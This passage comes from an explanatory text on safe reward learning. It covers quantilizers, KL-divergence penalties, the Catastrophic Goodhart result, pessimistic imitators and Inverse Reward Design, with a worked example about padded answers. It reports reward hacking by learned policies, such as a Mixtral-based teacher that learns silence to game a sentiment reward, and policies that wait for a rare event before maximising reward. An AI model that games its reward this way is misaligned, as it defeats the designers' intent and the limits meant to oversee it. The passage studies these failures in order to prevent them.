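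Syed and Schapire (2007) treated the problem as a game. As *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward. The adversary updates its weights by multiplication, much as Joshi and colleagues' reweighting rule does, and puts more weight on features where the learner does worse than the demonstrator. The learner can improve on the demonstrator if it knows which features are good. For example, a driver who has fewer collisions and leaves the road less often than the demonstrator is better under any weights that don't reward either event.

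The guarantee can fail if the true reward is outside the class. With length as the only feature, Match ties with the worse policy from earlier, which has the same average length but sometimes pads. Abbeel and Ng show that such losses are at most proportional to the largest error in the class's best approximation of the true reward. Here, the best linear function of length misses at least one of the three true values by 0.144, so two policies with the same average length can differ in true reward by up to 0.289.

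Under the optimality model, we can't get a useful class of rewards from the demonstrations, because the feasible set contains the constant reward, under which no policy improves on any other. The larger sets that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2026 contain it too, so their method also needs a poor policy for comparison.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different compromise in 2015. A *quantilizer* sorts an imitator's possible actions by reward and samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping the imitator's relative probabilities within that fraction. When $q=1$, it behaves exactly like the imitator, and as $q$ shrinks, it comes closer to always choosing the highest-reward action that the imitator could take.

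Let $D(a)$ be the imitator's probability of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's. Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the behaviour and rescaling it to sum to 1 multiplies each probability by at most $1/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, the expected cost is therefore

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

According to the summary in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the imitator's expected cost. This bound holds even if the learner does not know the cost function.

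Leak gives the padded answer 1% of the time. With $q=0.1$ and length as the reward, the top tenth of its behaviour is that 1% plus 9% in which it gives B. The quantilizer therefore pads 10% of the time, the full tenfold increase that the bound allows. Its true value is 0.90, which is worse than Leak's, but less selective quantilizers do better.

| Fraction $q$ | Share of padded answers | True value |
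|---|---|---|
| 1 (Leak) | 1% | 0.911 |
| 0.6 | 1.7% | 0.983 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.900 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

A quantilizer ranks policies by inferred reward, but only those that give each action at most $1/q$ times the imitator's probability. With $q=0.1$, this limit excludes AllC and ranks the other three in the order AllB, Leak, Match. The quantilizer has a higher inferred reward than any of these three because it gives padding the highest probability the limit allows.

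To choose $q$ well, the learner needs to know how much harm the imitator's behaviour already does. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, splits true reward into a stated part and an unstated part. If the unstated part is never positive and lowers the imitator's reward by at most $k$ on average, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its stated reward minus $k/q$. In the running example, the length reward overrates C by 5.27, so $k$ is about 0.053 for Leak. A learner that knew $k$ could calculate that, on the scale of the inferred reward, $q=0.1$ guarantees only 0.61, which is less than Leak's 0.63, while $q=0.5$ guarantees 0.77.

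Carey notes that no other strategy has a better guarantee under these conditions. If the reward can also underrate actions by any amount, a quantilizer may do worse than simple imitation or simple optimisation. If errors have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

In Carey's experiments, the stated rewards were poor proxies, such as how far a hopping robot leaned forwards. Policies optimised for them scored well on the proxy but did badly at the task, and quantilizers beat them in all three environments. Compared with imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving a car up a hill and at pinball. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, and it assumes exact probabilities, whereas the networks learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recordings.

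Repetition weakens the bound. If a disaster requires three rare actions in a row and the learner quantilizes each step separately with $q=0.1$, the disaster can become a thousand times as likely. Quantilizing whole sequences would limit the factor to ten, but it is harder because the learner must compare complete plans. MIRI warns that the method depends strongly on the base distribution. Its summary suggests that an agent that accepts any good-enough outcome might build a powerful optimiser to do its work, whereas a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the people it imitates almost never would.

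### A penalty for moving away from the imitator

Another way to limit optimisation is to subtract a penalty for divergence from the imitator $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Developers often use this penalty when they fine-tune language models on a learned reward. The number $\lambda$ sets its strength. To find the best policy, we can rewrite the objective as

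$$\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Only the divergence from $\pi^*$ depends on the policy, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating a prior, the imitator, on evidence supplied by the reward.

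With Leak as the imitator, the length reward and $\lambda=1$, Leak scores 0.68, Match 0.64, AllB 0.29 and AllC −0.55. The penalty puts AllC last, but the optimal policy, which scores 0.92, is the exponentially reweighted version of Leak from earlier. It pads 23% of the time, so its true value is only 0.72. With Match as the imitator, any padding would make the penalty infinite, and lowering $\lambda$ would move the optimal policy towards AllB. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the imitator gives the padded answer a probability of 1% or zero.

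The penalty keeps impossible outcomes impossible, but it restrains rare ones less than a quantilizer does. A policy with a divergence of 1 from the imitator can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to 9.5%, while a 0.1-quantilizer can raise it to at most one in 100,000.

How much harm this does depends on the reward's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true value plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if, over the imitator's outputs, the error is heavy-tailed and true value is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence from the imitator, yet are no better than it in true value.

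For example, suppose the imitator's outputs exceed a reward of $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy could produce rewards above 1,000 half a percent of the time instead of one time in a million. This raises its average reward by about 10 and gives it a divergence of about 0.04. With a threshold of a million instead, the policy gets the same gain by exceeding it only five times in a million outputs, and the divergence falls to about 0.00007. Hardly any outputs change, so true value hardly changes either. If the tail falls exponentially, as $e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 whatever the threshold.

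The result is more favourable if the error and true value are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value then rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper limit under the imitator. Independence is a strong condition. In one of their examples, true value is normally distributed, but the proxy has errors only for outputs of middling value. Very high scores then come mostly from those middling outputs, so harder selection can't produce excellent ones. The length reward in the running example also violates independence, because its only error is on the worst answer.

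Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. In one case, they searched for text that the reward model would overrate. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. But these tests measured the tails of the reward, not of its error. Gao and colleagues had also seen quality fall in their experiments with learned rewards, and Kwa and colleagues attribute that fall to dependence between error and true value.

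Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can create other errors. For example, a share-trading agent with a capped reward can receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalising divergence between occupancy measures instead of between action probabilities, but the heavy-tailed result also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures.

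### Why a learned imitator is a weak anchor

These penalties and quantilizers limit how far a learner departs from an imitator, but the trusted behaviour is the demonstrator's. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close to the imitator does not keep a learner close to the demonstrator. Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, whereas safety depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$. If the demonstrator is Match and both the imitator and the learner are Leak, the first divergence is 0.01 and the second is infinite, because Leak sometimes pads and Match never does.

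There is good reason to let an imitator give some probability to actions that are missing from the records. One formula for behaviour cloning in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) adds one imaginary record of every action, which keeps the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator small. If C, the padded answer, is on the list of possible answers, the formula turns the ten records into probabilities of 5/13 for A, 7/13 for B and 1/13 for C. Optimising the length reward with a penalty of $\lambda=1$ then raises padding from 8% to 71%. With a thousand records in the same proportions, the imitator pads 0.1% of the time and the optimised policy 2.9%.

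That improvement applies to familiar situations. Cohen and colleagues study unfamiliar ones, using an idealised imitator that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the demonstrator, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until a particular unprecedented event and then maximises reward. Both programs fit the records equally well. If the change adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator must give the longer program at least a millionth of the shorter one's weight. A learner can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward, while diverging from the imitator by at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats (natural-logarithm units), over its entire lifetime.

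More data helps very slowly, because it only reduces the number of simple events that have not happened yet. No real system is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument with the language model Mixtral. They trained a policy to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They let the policy diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

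With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. It used much of its allowed divergence at the start to establish the silence, after which Mixtral gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original Mixtral teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has such a silent teacher.

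Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total allowance. A learner's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average divergence per token stays small. The experiment supports the claim that learners exploit simple behaviour that an imitator can't rule out. The theoretical argument also assumes that the best ways to gain reward are usually simple, which the experiment doesn't test.

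Total variation distance is no better as a limit. A learner that starts from Match and may move a distance of 0.1 would shift 0.1 of probability from A to C, which gives a true value of 0.84. The earlier bound on losses still holds, but even starting from a perfect copy of the demonstrator doesn't prevent the learner from moving the full 0.1 to the action that the reward overrates most.

The proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. If Match and Leak are both plausible, A gets 0.396, B 0.594 and C zero. The remaining 0.01 is the probability of asking the demonstrator for help. If the true model is in the set, a learner's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting its divergence from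 the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator.

Requests for help become rarer over time, but someone must be available to answer them. The method also works only if the demonstrator is among the candidate models, and computing it exactly is infeasible. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this approximation where mistakes could be catastrophic.

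### Treating the reward as evidence

The other combinations accept a reward and restrict how far the learner follows it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training maps contain none. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava when it encounters it.

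A robot that knows where Alice tested her reward can reason differently. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training maps, so her choice is no evidence against it. The researchers assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward $\tilde w$ if it leads to behaviour that is good by the true reward $w^*$ in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

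Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature vector when the robot optimises $\tilde w$ in training, and $\beta$ measures how well the designer chooses rewards. Combining this likelihood with a prior gives a probability for every candidate reward. One approximation treats the designed reward as $\beta$ demonstrations with average features $\tilde\phi$ and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them. The same reasoning therefore applies to rewards inferred from real demonstrations.

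The robot still has to act on its uncertainty. Maximising expected reward isn't enough, because it is the same as optimising the average reward, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do with their centroids. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample plausible rewards and choose the plan that does best under the worst of them. This ranking makes sense only with a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward changes its worst case without changing its meaning.

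The running example shows how much the reference point matters. One reward that fitted the ten records rises with length, and another peaks at 200 words. The table gives each policy's worst result under these two rewards, measured first against the demonstrator's average and then against the padded answer.

| Policy | Worst case relative to the demonstrator | Worst case relative to the padded answer |
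|---|---|---|
| AllB | 0.16 | −3.24 |
| Match | 0 | −3.41 |
| Leak | −0.03 | −3.37 |
| AllC | −3.08 | 0 |

The ranking is correct when policies are measured against the demonstrator, and it is then another version of the worst-case gain $G$, but the same cautious ranking puts AllC first when they are measured against the padded answer. Of the several reference points compared in the simulations, the average features from training worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

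Inverse Reward Design measured how often a robot entered lava on test maps that were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided lava. It also avoided most lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava indicator. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the robot had to both find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned from those labels and work out how uncertain that reward was. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, and the robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

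The caution that keeps the robot out of lava would also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will solve this problem. Their method also requires a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, for instance, there might be no linear reward that penalised lava without also penalising something harmless.
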